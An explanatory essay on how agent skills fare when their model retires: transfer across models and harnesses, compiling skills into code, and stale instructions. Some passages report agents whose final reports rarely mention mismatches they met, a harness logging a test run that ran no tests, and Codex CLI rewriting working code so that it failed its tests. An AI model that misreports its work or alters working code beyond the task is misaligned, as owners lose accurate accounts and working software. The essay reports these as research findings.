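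The harness can matter just as much. With the same skill for scheduling workdays, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in BareAgent, a minimal harness that Chen, Xia and colleagues built, and 0 in OpenCode, a fuller one. In OpenCode, the model wrote one malformed label in its output file, which made the whole file unreadable to the software that received it. The researchers attribute the error to the long tool documentation that OpenCode places in the model's context.

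They also removed a software library that two skills needed. The success rates of two Qwen models fell to between 33% and 67%, and the models generated two to four times as much text trying workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time, but it used 56–69% more output tokens because it had to diagnose the problem and install the library itself.

This last case matters to anyone who plans to replace a strong model with a cheaper one. The strong model may have been repairing a faulty skill or a badly prepared machine on every run, while the owner saw only correct results and a somewhat higher bill. The fault would first cause failures under the successor.

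Chen, Xia and colleagues propose adapting a skill's instructions to each model. Their system, SkVM, tests a model on 26 basic abilities, such as following a procedure with branches or running a command with several parameters. It compares the results with what the skill requires and rewrites the parts that are too hard for the model. When one model could not work out relative file paths, for example, SkVM replaced them with full paths. It can also turn recurring code templates into functions that run without the model.

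Skills rewritten in this way lowered scores on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the originals. Testing Qwen3-30B took about half an hour and cost 8 cents, so an owner could afford to repeat the test for every successor. SkVM fits each rewritten version to one combination of model and harness, which is a good reason to keep the original text too.

### Is a model upgrade only a change of harness?

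Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) are less concerned about model changes in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*. They built a skill at Airbnb that drafts guidance for customer-support staff. They write that a skill runs unchanged on any capable harness and that "a model upgrade is just a harness change", because they treat the model as something the harness supplies, like its tools.

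The skill tells an agent to read a support case, search the company's internal articles, draft steps to resolve the case, and save extracts that support them. A script compares each extract with the article it cites and rejects any that does not match word for word, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. In a test on 132 real cases, a judge model rated the agent's guidance as equivalent to staff-approved guidance in 99.2% of them. The judge found the extracts sufficient to reconstruct the procedure in 83.3% of cases.

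The claim holds for whatever the script checks. If Airbnb connected a different model, the script would still reject an invented quotation. But no script checks whether the guidance fits the case. In the one case where the guidance failed, the agent was wrong about which phase of the procedure the customer was in, and word-for-word extracts would not have prevented that. A successor model could make such mistakes more or less often.

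The experiment cannot settle how written instructions perform on a successor model, because Bako and colleagues used only one model, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, to write the guidance. A later comparison would also be difficult because they called the judge model by the alias "gpt-4.1" without recording the dated version, and they cannot recover that information. OpenAI ends access to GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so after that anyone testing a successor would have to rescore the old outputs and score the new ones with a different judge.

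Even if an upgrade amounts to a change of harness, it can also affect performance. In the SkVM experiments, a single model's average scores with the original skills differed by up to 13 points between OpenCode and OpenClaw, another full-featured harness. However, *SkillOpt* (2026), which presents a method for improving skills through repeated trials, tested moving skills between harnesses while keeping GPT-5.5 as the model. In those tests and in others that changed the model or the benchmark, nearly every transferred skill still did better than no skill.

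An owner who leaves a provider often changes the model and the agent framework at once. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested such a move by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, running in Google's Gemini CLI, skills built from GPT-5.3-Codex's runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They present this as a test of transfer between frameworks, but the model changed too, so the test cannot show whether the model or the framework caused any difference in success. They plot the scores in a chart but do not give the numbers.

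Their other experiments show more about how much a skill's value depends on the pair of model and harness that uses it. They distilled skills for each pair in the same way, from three successful and two failed runs. On the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark, these skills raised the success rate of GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex from 53.9% to 73.3%. For Gemini in Gemini CLI, the rate fell from 56.2% to 54.6%.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering skills, takes a similar view. It defines a skill's usefulness as its effect relative to what a given agent and model would do without it, so a good result with one agent and model does not necessarily carry over to another. Li lists predicting whether a skill will work with a given agent and model, before running it, as an open problem.

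### Moving the same text between models

Several studies have given skills made with one model to other models while all the models were available. In one of the clearest comparisons, *SkillRevise* (2026) took 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded with skills it had produced, and gave those skills unchanged to four other models. It also tested each model with no skill and with skills revised for that model.

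| Model running the tasks | No skill | Skills made by GPT-5.5 | Skills revised for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 41 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 57 | 27 of 57 | 38 of 57 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 of 57 | 19 of 57 | 33 of 57 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 of 57 | 11 of 57 | 26 of 57 |

Every model did better with GPT-5.5's skills than with none, which is the usual measure of success in this research. A comparison with the old model is more relevant to someone whose model is about to retire. An owner who moved these skills from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 would have lost 24 of the 57 tasks, and one who moved them to Kimi 2.6 would have lost 38. The table overstates these losses somewhat, because the experimenters selected tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded, and GPT-5.5 might well fail some of them on a second attempt. The right-hand column shows how much of the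 loss an owner might recover by revising the skills for the successor.

The penalty can be much smaller. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pass rates of six other models by roughly 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% of tasks with Claude's skills and 69.8% with its own. In *SkillAdam* (2026), skills moved to GPT-5.4-mini kept on average 81.3% of their score on the original model, compared with 76.2% for skills made with SkillOpt. *SkillAdam* suggests that its method captures the procedure rather than wording that suits one model, but does not test that explanation separately.

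The model that writes a skill can be larger than the model that uses it, or simply different. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, skills written by two other models. Its method writes a short correction after a failed task and keeps it only if a second attempt with the correction succeeds. It merges several corrections into a broader skill only if the merged text still works on all the tasks they came from.

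Over four tasks, skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, raised the small model's average score by 26.28 percentage points. Skills written by GPT-5.4 raised it by 20.78 points. Both sets helped on every task. Results from one small model using skills written by two others are not enough to show that skills transfer better within a family.

He and Yang also ran two rival methods, ACE and SkillCAT, which produced some of the worst results for transferred skills. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 36.91% over six tasks with no skill. With skills written by the larger Qwen model, it averaged 34.41% using ACE and 35.93% using SkillCAT. The change of model is not the only cause, since both methods also left the larger model slightly below its own no-skill score. But the harm was sometimes much greater on the smaller model. On a set of cipher puzzles, SkillCAT's skills lowered the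 larger model's score from 76.00% to 73.33% and the smaller model's from 65.33% to 18.67%, a drop that an owner could hardly have predicted by testing the skills only on the larger model.

The evidence is mixed on whether skills hurt weaker models most. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found gains of 5.5 to 22 points across several model families, with smaller models generally gaining more. Its scores depend heavily on whether a model follows the choices set out in the skill, while the SkVM experiments measured whether the task was completed. A small model has more room to improve but also more ways to misread a text, so it can gain more on average than a large model and still do worse on more individual tasks. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), a study of skills written by models, found that neither a model's size nor how plausible a skill looks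 reliably predicts whether the skill will help.

A model's strength still limits what a skill can achieve. *VeriSkill* (2026) used Codex to develop a skill for Dafny, a language for writing programs along with machine-checked proofs that they are correct, then moved the skill unchanged to another harness and other models. All of these models improved, by 15.3 to 43.7 percentage points, but the weaker ones still ended with lower scores because they could not carry out the strategy as faithfully. In its authoring guide, Anthropic advises testing a skill with every model you plan to use, and warns that instructions that work perfectly for Opus may need more detail for Haiku, its smaller and cheaper model.

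### When the successor is stronger

A stronger successor can do more with the same text. It may fill in steps the author left out, or work around a missing library as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* suggests that as models improve, they may eventually need only a description of what a skill should achieve and will work out the rest.

A stronger model may also stop needing the skill, and the skill can then hurt its performance. *SkillDuet* (2026) extracted skills from a model's early attempts at ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and kept the wording fixed while training the model for 150 steps. The skills raised the success rate by an average of 26.98 percentage points in the first 50 steps and 9.64 points in the next 50, but lowered it by 2.00 points in the last 50.

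Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Next Rollout*, measured such changes one skill at a time. They define the usefulness of a skill s as

M(s) = E[V₁ − V₀],

where V₁ is the expected success of the model with the skill and V₀ its expected success with a control text that leaves out the skill's specific guidance. E is the average over the situations in which the model used the skill. They calculated M before and after a training update to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and started both versions from the same points in recorded tasks, so that neither had an easier situation.

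Many skills became less useful on a successor model, even though their wording stayed the same. Across six benchmarks, usefulness declined in 58 of 138 evaluations. The share ranged from 32% on ALFWorld to 54.5% on LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning. The LogicBench figure is imprecise because it covers only 11 skills.

The two training studies cover successive versions of one model, which is closer to an upgrade than a swap between companies is. But the models in those studies were trained on the same tasks the skills covered. A provider's new model has usually not been trained on the office's payments check, so its need for the six steps may fall more slowly, or not at all.

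M can also fall whether results improve or get worse. Suppose the old model scored 60% without a skill and 90% with it, for a gain of 30 points. The gain drops to zero if the successor scores 95% with or without the skill, and also if it scores 20% either way. In the first case the owner can drop the skill, but in the second the owner has a serious problem. *Beyond Gain* (2026) makes this point about managing collections of skills, and recommends removing a skill only when the model does well enough without it, judged separately for each model that uses the collection. A team that runs an old model and its successor side by side might have to keep a skill for one and drop it for the other.

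Some instructions exist to prevent unauthorised actions rather than to raise benchmark scores. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) considers developers who upgrade a model and then delete any instruction whose removal does not hurt its benchmark results. In one example, a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera contains both technical tips and a rule about consent. If the household has already consented in every test task, deleting the rule does not change the results, and the developers may take it for a redundant tip. The paper's remedy is to add matched tests in which the household has not consented, and to accept a deletion only if the agent takes no unauthorised action in them.

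The payments check could run into the same problem. If the office added a line telling the agent never to contact suppliers, rerunning a year of past months without that line might show no difference, because the model had no reason to write to anyone.

### What owners do at a real retirement

The experiments so far compare models that were all available, or successive versions of one model in training. *When the Model Retires* (2026) instead examines 3,933 code changes in which open-source applications replaced a model that its provider had retired. The study covers applications rather than skills, but the prompts in those applications are also written instructions for a model.

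Developers seldom adjusted those instructions. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and 11% added an assertion or a line of evaluation code. Just 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. Most developers who named the new model stayed with the same provider, typically moving to its designated successor, such as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Only 8% switched providers, and those who reported that something had broken were no more likely to switch.

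Leaving a prompt alone may have been the right decision in many cases, but without a test, the developers had little way of knowing. The study covers changes to their code but not the applications' performance before and after, so it does not show how many prompts worked less well on the new model.

Researchers run into the same difficulty. Before Jiang, Huang and colleagues had finished their experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex became unavailable, at least under the access they had been using. They ran the remaining tests with GPT-5.4 and warned readers not to compare the two sets of results directly. An office that changes its interpreter model has the same reason to be careful when comparing this month's list with last month's.

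The best time to compare the old model with its successor is during the notice period, while both are still available. Owners could copy the design of *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), in which an old and a new model each write notes and then both read both sets. This helps separate faults in the writing from faults in the reading. An office that runs its payments check on Claude Opus 4.5 has until 22 January 2027 to run that model and Claude Opus 5.5 on records from the same past months. After that date, it can still compare the successor's lists with saved ones, but it can no longer run the old model on a new case.

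## Skills that mix code and instructions, and turning one into the other

The office can learn how much its payments check depends on the model by running the old model and its successor on the same past months. It can also reduce that dependence by moving some of the six steps into code before the old model retires. Many published skills can be changed in a similar way, because they already combine fragments of code with steps that need judgement.

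### How much of a skill is code

Chen and colleagues, who built the SkVM system, used a language model to help classify 15,063 public skills with more than 100 downloads each. They found that 75% contained code-like fragments, such as shell commands or snippets of script in which only a few values change between uses. 76% had explicit procedural structure, meaning numbered steps, branches, or steps that use earlier results. By main purpose, 52% of the skills explained how to use a particular tool, 28% set out a procedure, and 20% guided a model in producing content such as prose or web pages.

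A model has to turn the code fragments in a SKILL.md file into something that runs. One weather skill, for example, contains templates for the command that fetches a forecast, and the model fills in the city, day and output format before running it. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 79.3% of 11,497 software-engineering skills listed commands. Skills that come with runnable files are much rarer. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found scripts in 3,574 of 31,132 skills, or 11.5%. In a far larger collection that *SkillsBench* (2026) describes, 59.9% of the skills with reachable source consisted of a single SKILL.md file.

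*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a curated library of 163 research skills, 105 of which include scripts. The paper notes that a skill with only documentation leaves the implementation to the agent.

When no model is available, the scripts in a mixed skill can still run, but nothing chooses their order, passes results between them or carries out the written steps. Anthropic's PDF skill, for instance, would still have a script that lists a form's fields, but no model to match those fields to a customer's details. A person can take over by reading SKILL.md, starting each script and copying the results across. How well a skill works without a model depends less on the amount of code than on what the code does. A skill could be nine-tenths code and still be useless to a scheduler if the other tenth is the written instructions for choosing which script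 to run first.

### From written steps to a program

*SIGIL* compiles a written skill by translating it once into a program for later runs. The program carries out the prescribed steps in order and calls a model only where the skill requires judgement or leaves a subtask open. For example, one public skill covers healthcare software that must comply with HIPAA, a US privacy law. It requires an agent to recognise protected health information, and to check that a particular contract is in place before sending that information to an outside company. The program needs a model to recognise the information, but can make sure without one that the check comes first.

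The compiler works in four stages:

1. A model reads SKILL.md and its supporting files and extracts the requirements. For each one, it records the source passage, any conditions, and whether the action is required, optional or prohibited. It also matches the tools in the text to software that is actually available. A model critic then compares the result with the source, and the compiler repeats the extraction where the critic finds something missing.
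2. The model expresses the requirements in a set of 13 basic instructions and joins them into a graph. The graph fixes the order of the steps and the type of each value that passes between them, such as a choice between two labels.
3. The compiler checks that the types match, that every tool exists and that the graph accounts for every requirement. It repairs simple defects itself and returns the others to the model. If errors remain after a set number of attempts, compilation fails.
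4. Fixed rules translate the graph into Jac, a programming language with built-in support for model calls. No model takes part in this stage.

In the finished program, a step runs as ordinary code if the skill supplies a script or tool for it. If the step needs interpretation, the program sends a model a narrow question. If the skill leaves a whole subtask open, the program hands it to an agent. In the HIPAA example, the model must choose between the labels "health information" and "not health information". The program can then look up the contract in a registry, if one is available, and it can reach the sending step only if the contract is valid. This guarantees the order of the steps, but the model's label can still be wrong.

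The researchers tested 11 public skills for work such as audits, privacy compliance and clinical reports, where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly. Each skill had three tasks, and each of the 33 tasks ran three times per configuration. The models were Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The main measure was adherence, the share of a skill's applicable requirements that a run satisfied, including their order.

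Average adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0% across the four models with the plain SKILL.md text, and was 100% for all four with programs compiled by Claude Opus 5. Programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 96.4% and 100%. Opus 5 also followed its own compiled programs better than the text, so the benefit does not depend on a stronger model compiling the skill for a weaker one.

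Better wording achieved much less. With GPT-4o, a method that revises instructions in response to feedback raised adherence from 32.6% to 37.2%.

Three of the models used 21–45% fewer tokens with the compiled programs. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, because it had been stopping before the end of the written procedure and now completed it. These figures exclude compilation. On the 87 tasks of *SkillsBench*, the average share of checks passed rose by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

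The perfect adherence scores call for some caution. GPT-5 drafted the lists of requirements, which experts then corrected, and it also judged every run. For compiled skills, it could inspect the program as well as the record of the run, but runs from plain text had no program to inspect. A score of 100% for a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B, even on steps that relied on the small model's own judgement, may partly reflect lenient judging. The gains on *SkillsBench* are more reassuring because they were measured by the benchmark's own checks.

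Misreadings of the source text are harder to rule out. The compiler can check mechanically that a value has the right type, but only a model judges whether the graph matches what the skill's author meant. GPT-5.6 Sol left out 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. Every run of the compiled program repeats such an omission, whereas an interpreter model may overlook a sentence one month and notice it the next. The researchers compiled each skill only once with each model, so a second attempt might turn out differently. They do not present the 11 skills as a typical sample.

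Compilation also leaves a lot of work for a model. In the programs Claude Opus 5 produced, program structure covered 83.7% of the mandatory requirements, and the rest remained written instructions. That 83.7% includes steps where the program forces a model call but the model supplies the answer. When the model that answers those calls retires, the owner still needs a successor, though for narrower questions. The results with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a strong model could compile the skill before retiring, and a small open-weight model could then answer the remaining questions for as long as the owner keeps a copy of it.

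### Learning from runs that worked

A skill's text alone may not give a compiler enough information. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compiled skills before seeing any run. The compiled programs failed visibly on 32 of 84 tasks and returned wrong answers without an error on another 10. The model had to guess details of the working environment and was often wrong. Scores rose on 10 tasks and fell on 12. *SIGIL* also compiles without a recorded run, yet it reported large gains on the same benchmark. The two studies used different compilers, models and harnesses, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

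Ni and colleagues then built SkillCache, which compiles a record of one completed run. It combines neighbouring mechanical steps into programs, keeps steps that need judgement as written instructions, and replaces values that depend on the request with placeholders. It replays the programs in a fresh sandbox before accepting the result. If three attempts fail, it produces a written procedure instead. The original skill stays available so a model can take over any step whose program fails.

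On repeated requests, SkillCache used far fewer tokens, and scores stayed about the same. The saving was 81% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the tasks and 74% when Claude Opus 4.8 did. Each of the 87 tasks was compiled three times with each model.

| Result of compilation | Cases with Sonnet 4.6 | Cases with Opus 4.8 | Model calls per later run (Sonnet / Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 178 | 134 | 3.0 / 3.4 |
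| Programs and written steps | 65 | 113 | 8.6 / 10.1 |
| Written procedure only | 18 | 14 | 20.9 / 12.0 |

Even when every step had become a program, a run still took about three model calls to decide whether the saved procedure fit the request, fill in the placeholders and reply to the user. A scheduler could do all of these tasks only for a job with a fixed date and a predictable file name.

The saved programs that Claude Opus 4.8 had compiled also raised the average scores of three open-weight models by 16 to 25 percentage points, bringing them close to Opus 4.8's own score. A company that relies on a closed model could therefore transfer some of the model's competence before access ends. It should at least save records of good runs, because a successor might be able to compile them later.

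A program compiled from one good run can also have a value from the first request hard-coded into it. The program can still pass the replay, which uses the original inputs. Three of the programs from Sonnet 4.6 had this fault and gave wrong answers when the inputs changed. A payments check compiled from the March run might keep reading the March file, and an owner who tested it only on March would not notice.

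SkVM instead creates functions from code that the model writes repeatedly. When an owner installs a skill, SkVM looks for code fragments with a fixed shape. For each one, it prepares a signature, which is a pattern that matching code must fit, and a template with gaps for the changing values. It then compares the signature with the code that the model writes on each run. After several matches in a row, it turns the template into a function, and later requests use the function without the model rewriting the code. If the function fails, SkVM goes back to the model.

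This cut each run of PDF content extraction from 10–15 seconds to 0.2–0.6 seconds. Fetching the current weather became about five times faster, and most of the remaining delay came from the weather service. The forecast skill never changed form because the model wrote its code differently from the template, so all eight runs went through the model.

This method needs the model to run the skill several times before it is retired, but a monthly payments check would run only about twice during a 60-day notice period. The office could produce more matches by running the check on past months. It should also confirm which fragments have become functions.

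In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for procedures shared by many successful runs. GPT-4o rewrote the records of those runs as programs, divided them into smaller goals, and grouped the parts that followed the same pattern. It then wrote a Python function for each group, and the researchers kept only those that passed tests on other tasks. They ended up with 5 functions for ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and 20 for WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites.

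One ALFWorld function takes a list of places and the name of an object. It goes to each place in turn, opens it if it is closed, and stops when the object appears. The functions use only the environment's actions and Python's standard library and make no model calls, so each one is a code skill. The agent's model still has to choose a function, supply the places and the object, read the result, and do whatever the functions do not cover.

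Six models used the library unchanged. On ALFWorld, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, above the 96.3% that GPT-4o scored without the library. The gains on WebArena were smaller: GPT-4o rose from 23.9% to 29.1%, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at 18.0%. No function calls failed on ALFWorld, but 21.5% failed on WebArena. The smaller model can keep calling the functions after GPT-4o is retired.

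The form of the procedures made little difference to GPT-4o's success. The model completed 129 of 134 ALFWorld tasks with no library, 130 with the procedures left as text, and 133 with the functions. The text used more than twice as many input tokens. Guo and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with weaker models, which might depend more on having the procedures as code.

### Compiling the payments check by hand

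An office can compile a short skill without any of these systems. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test for which steps to turn into code. A step can become code if its inputs and outputs are explicit, its procedure is clear, the necessary tools exist, and software can check both that the step may begin and that it has worked. A step that depends on context stays with the model.

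| Written step | Compiled version | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file of payments | Code works out the file's name from the date | None |
| 2. Group payments by supplier | Code uses a saved table of names for each supplier | For names not in the table |
| 3. Compare payments of similar size | Code selects pairs whose amounts differ by 1% or less | Once, to choose the limit |
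| 4. Judge whether two payments look like duplicates | A model answers "duplicate", "separate" or "unsure" | For every selected pair |
| 5. Write down each suspected pair with a reason | Code records the payments and the model's reason | For the reason |
| 6. Save the list | Code saves it | None |

In step two, an owner can keep some of a model's competence as plain data. Before the old model is retired, the office asks it to compare all the supplier names in past records. Someone checks the answers and saves them in a table. The program can then treat "Harlow Paper" and "Harlow Paper Ltd" as one supplier without calling a model, and it needs help only with new names.

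Compiling step three changes the skill, even though the step looks mechanical. "Similar size" had no fixed meaning until the office chose a limit of 1%. The program will now compare payments of £480 and £476 but not £480 and £470, whatever else they have in common. A model asked to compile the skill would also have to choose a limit, and the office might never learn that the model had chosen one.

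Only step four needs a model every month, and it involves few cases. A month with 400 payments has 79,800 possible pairs, and the first three steps might narrow these to ten. If no model responds, the program should put all ten on the list and mark them as unjudged. The finance manager could then check them in a few minutes.

Larger skills may remain more dependent on a model. In an ALFWorld test by Yang and colleagues, programs performed 87% of the agent's actions, but an average task still took 14.9 model calls, compared with 20.0 without a skill. The share of actions moved into code is therefore a poor guide to whether a skill can work without a model.

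### What happens to refusals

Steps that have been turned into code can outlast the model, but safeguards in a model no longer apply to them. The altered payments check described earlier, for example, sends the supplier list to an outside address. If the check is kept as written instructions, the model that follows them can refuse each month. If a model compiles the check into a program, it can refuse only while writing the code, and even a much more cautious successor has no opportunity to object.

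The model calls that remain offer weaker protection than before, because a model given only one step is less able to recognise that the whole procedure is harmful. In the compiled payments check, the model receives two payments and three permitted answers. *SIGIL* similarly gives each call only the inputs and guidance for one step, which reduced tokens per call by a factor of four to six.

On the other hand, compiling can make a written rule more reliable. The HIPAA program blocks the transfer whenever the contract is missing, whichever model labels the data, while the same rule in plain text works only if the model follows it. But a model may also apply caution that nobody wrote down, such as questioning a transfer to an unfamiliar recipient, and a compiler can't reproduce what isn't in the text. Before converting a skill, an owner should check past runs for cases where the old model refused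 or asked for confirmation, and where it was right to, add those conditions to the skill explicitly.

### From old code to new instructions

An owner may also want to convert code into written instructions, perhaps because nobody can maintain an old program or because its fixed rule misses too many cases. A model can read the code and write instructions for other models to follow.

*Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories* (Bi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that turns public software into skills. The framework maps a project's files, searches for procedures that could be useful elsewhere, and writes each one as a SKILL.md file. It also copies useful scripts into the same folder after removing fixed file paths and passwords, so the resulting skill often mixes code and instructions.

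The framework deliberately leaves out details that belong only to the original project, and some of those may matter. One of its example skills checks an image's layout by placing a 10 × 10 grid over it and moving objects that overlap too much. The published excerpt includes an overlap threshold but not its value. Bi and colleagues report a 40% gain in how well videos convey knowledge, but this figure comes from the original video system. They do not measure how closely the extracted skills reproduce what the code did.

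*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) measures how well written specifications match 15 programs in COBOL, a language common in older business systems. One model call produced questions about each program's behaviour, with answers taken from the code. Another answered the same questions using only the specification, and a third compared the answers. In the paper's worked example, the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000 and an extra discount to premium customers. A specification that gives 20% on that order contradicts the code, while one that omits the premium discount has a gap.

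At first, the specifications agreed with the code on 58.7% of 911 questions, with 120 contradictions and 256 gaps. Over seven rounds, a model revised them in response to its mistakes on other questions, and agreement rose to 88.5%, with 46 contradictions and 59 gaps remaining.

Progress slowed because revisions also broke things. Let F be the share of questions on which the text and the code agree, π the share of failures that a revision repairs, and r the share of correct answers that it spoils. After the revision,

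F′ = (1 − r)F + π(1 − F).

Repairs and new faults balance when F = π/(π + r). In the last round, for the 13 programs that could be understood on their own, π was 0.373 and r was 0.029, which gives a ceiling of about 0.93. Their score had already reached that level, so more rounds of the same kind would probably have improved it little.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, judged the answers and revised the text, so its blind spots could affect every stage. The comparison also tolerated some loss of detail and could accept a statement that a limit exists in place of the exact limit. That may be enough for a reader who can check the code, but it is risky for an instruction skill. If a model described the original payments program as flagging equal payments made "close together", the three-day limit would be lost and each interpreter model would choose its own.

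The office can guard against this by keeping the old program for as long as it runs and running both versions on data from the same past months. A person should then check any pair that appears on only one list. The new instructions may have left out part of the rule, or they may have caught "Harlow Paper Ltd", which the program always missed.

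## How stored skills go out of date, and who repairs them

A skill can also stop working while its model is still in service, because something else it relies on has changed. For example, the bank that supplies the office's payment file might rename the "payee" column to "beneficiary", which could break a skill that looks for "payee" even though nobody has edited the skill.

The payments program's next step depends on how its author handled missing data. If the program stops when it cannot find a column, the office gets an error and no list. If it treats a missing payee as blank, all payments appear to have the same payee, so the program flags any two equal amounts within three days of each other. The finance manager would probably notice the false alarms. A renamed date column could be worse, because if the program skips rows that have no date, it saves an empty list, which looks like a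 month without duplicates.

A model following the written steps will probably recognise "beneficiary" as the supplier and carry on. But if the new file has separate columns for the beneficiary and the account holder, the model has to guess which one to group by, and a wrong guess can still produce a plausible list.

*Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside changes into four kinds: changes to facts, interfaces, execution boundaries (the conditions a skill runs under and the output it must deliver) and policies. For the office, a supplier's new name is a change of fact. The bank changes an interface when it renames a column or closes its download service, and a new version of Python changes an execution boundary. The finance manager changes a policy by deciding that parking charges no longer need checking. Policy changes can be the hardest to notice because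 nothing fails. The program and the written steps both keep producing a list that the office no longer wants.

### An illustration of decay

Suppose a skill has k independent dependencies, and each has a chance q of breaking in any year. The chance that the skill is still intact after t years is

(1 − q)^(kt).

The payments program depends on about five things: the bank's column names, its date format, the password, Python, and the library that reads the file. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each has a 10% chance of changing in a given year.

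| Dependencies | Intact after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 4% |

With five dependencies, a skill's chance of surviving falls to one half after about 16 months. Breakages tend to happen together, since a bank that redesigns its file may change the columns and the date format at once. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of survival for a given value of q. It also fits the loss of an interpreter model badly, because the provider announces the date in advance.

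Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, checked 49 real software-engineering skills for outdated assumptions and confirmed at least one in 22 of them. Their software typically extracted about 22 assumptions from each skill. If these were independent and equally likely to break, each would have had roughly a 3% chance of having broken by the time of the check. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the extracted items do not affect how the skill works. Converting it to a yearly rate would require knowing the skills' ages.

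### Models that work around outdated text

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models cope with outdated instructions. It used the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every session, which a model has to interpret much as it interprets a skill. The study took one outdated line from each of three active software projects: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. All three lines named paths that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then worked on 22 bugs in 732 runs, with the line left as it was, corrected or removed.

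With the outdated line in place, the agents used the old test command in 78 of 80 runs and the old procedure in 55 of 80. In 84 runs, they never went to the old code location, because none of those tasks needed it. In 130 of the 133 runs where they used the old command or procedure, they then found the current one, typically two tool calls later. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had.

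The file's owner would have learned little from this success, because only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the mismatch. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, though nobody had asked them to. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, yet the harness recorded the command as successful. A model can work around the same outdated line in every session until the model is retired, and its successor then starts from the same text.

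Agents are less likely to recover from an outdated instruction when it still appears to work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while the working code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the code no longer passed the project's own tests.

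Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page cannot redirect the model. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Mixed skills can have the same conflict. If the office changes the limit in its script from three days to five but leaves "three days" in SKILL.md, a model might change the script back. The added sentence would prevent that, but it would do harm if the office had instead updated the text and forgotten the script.

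Outdated guidance can also lead a model away from a working method. *ScienceCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate scientific software, describes a run in which Grok-4.6 had to display the orbits of dwarf planets, but not of moons, in the astronomy program Celestia. The control it needed was visible from the start, but the model followed guidance written for an older interface and used up its allowed actions looking for menu entries that no longer existed.

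### Repairing the text

To repair a skill, someone first has to find out which assumption has failed. Fan and colleagues' monitor, SkillGuard, uses a model to list a skill's assumptions about the outside world. The model also separates the assumptions the skill relies on from incidental mentions. For example, a version number matters in a list of required packages but not in a comment. SkillGuard then checks the assumptions the skill relies on against package registries, web addresses and similar sources. It flagged 14 of the 49 real skills. Two of these first counted as false alarms, but reviewers later judged them outdated too. SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 skills that the researchers had already confirmed as outdated.

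In a test by Fan and colleagues, a model repaired stale skills much more often when it was told what had changed. When told only that a skill was stale, it repaired the skill at the first attempt in 10% of cases. It succeeded in 60% of cases when given a plain description of the change, and in 78% when given a record of the failed assumption and its place in the text. The sample was too small to establish a difference between the last two rates. The test for success was also narrow, because it mainly checked that the new value had replaced the old one and did not run the skill. In a breakdown for one model, repair failed in all three cases where a service had changed its authentication. Such a change can require a new sequence of steps, not just a new value.

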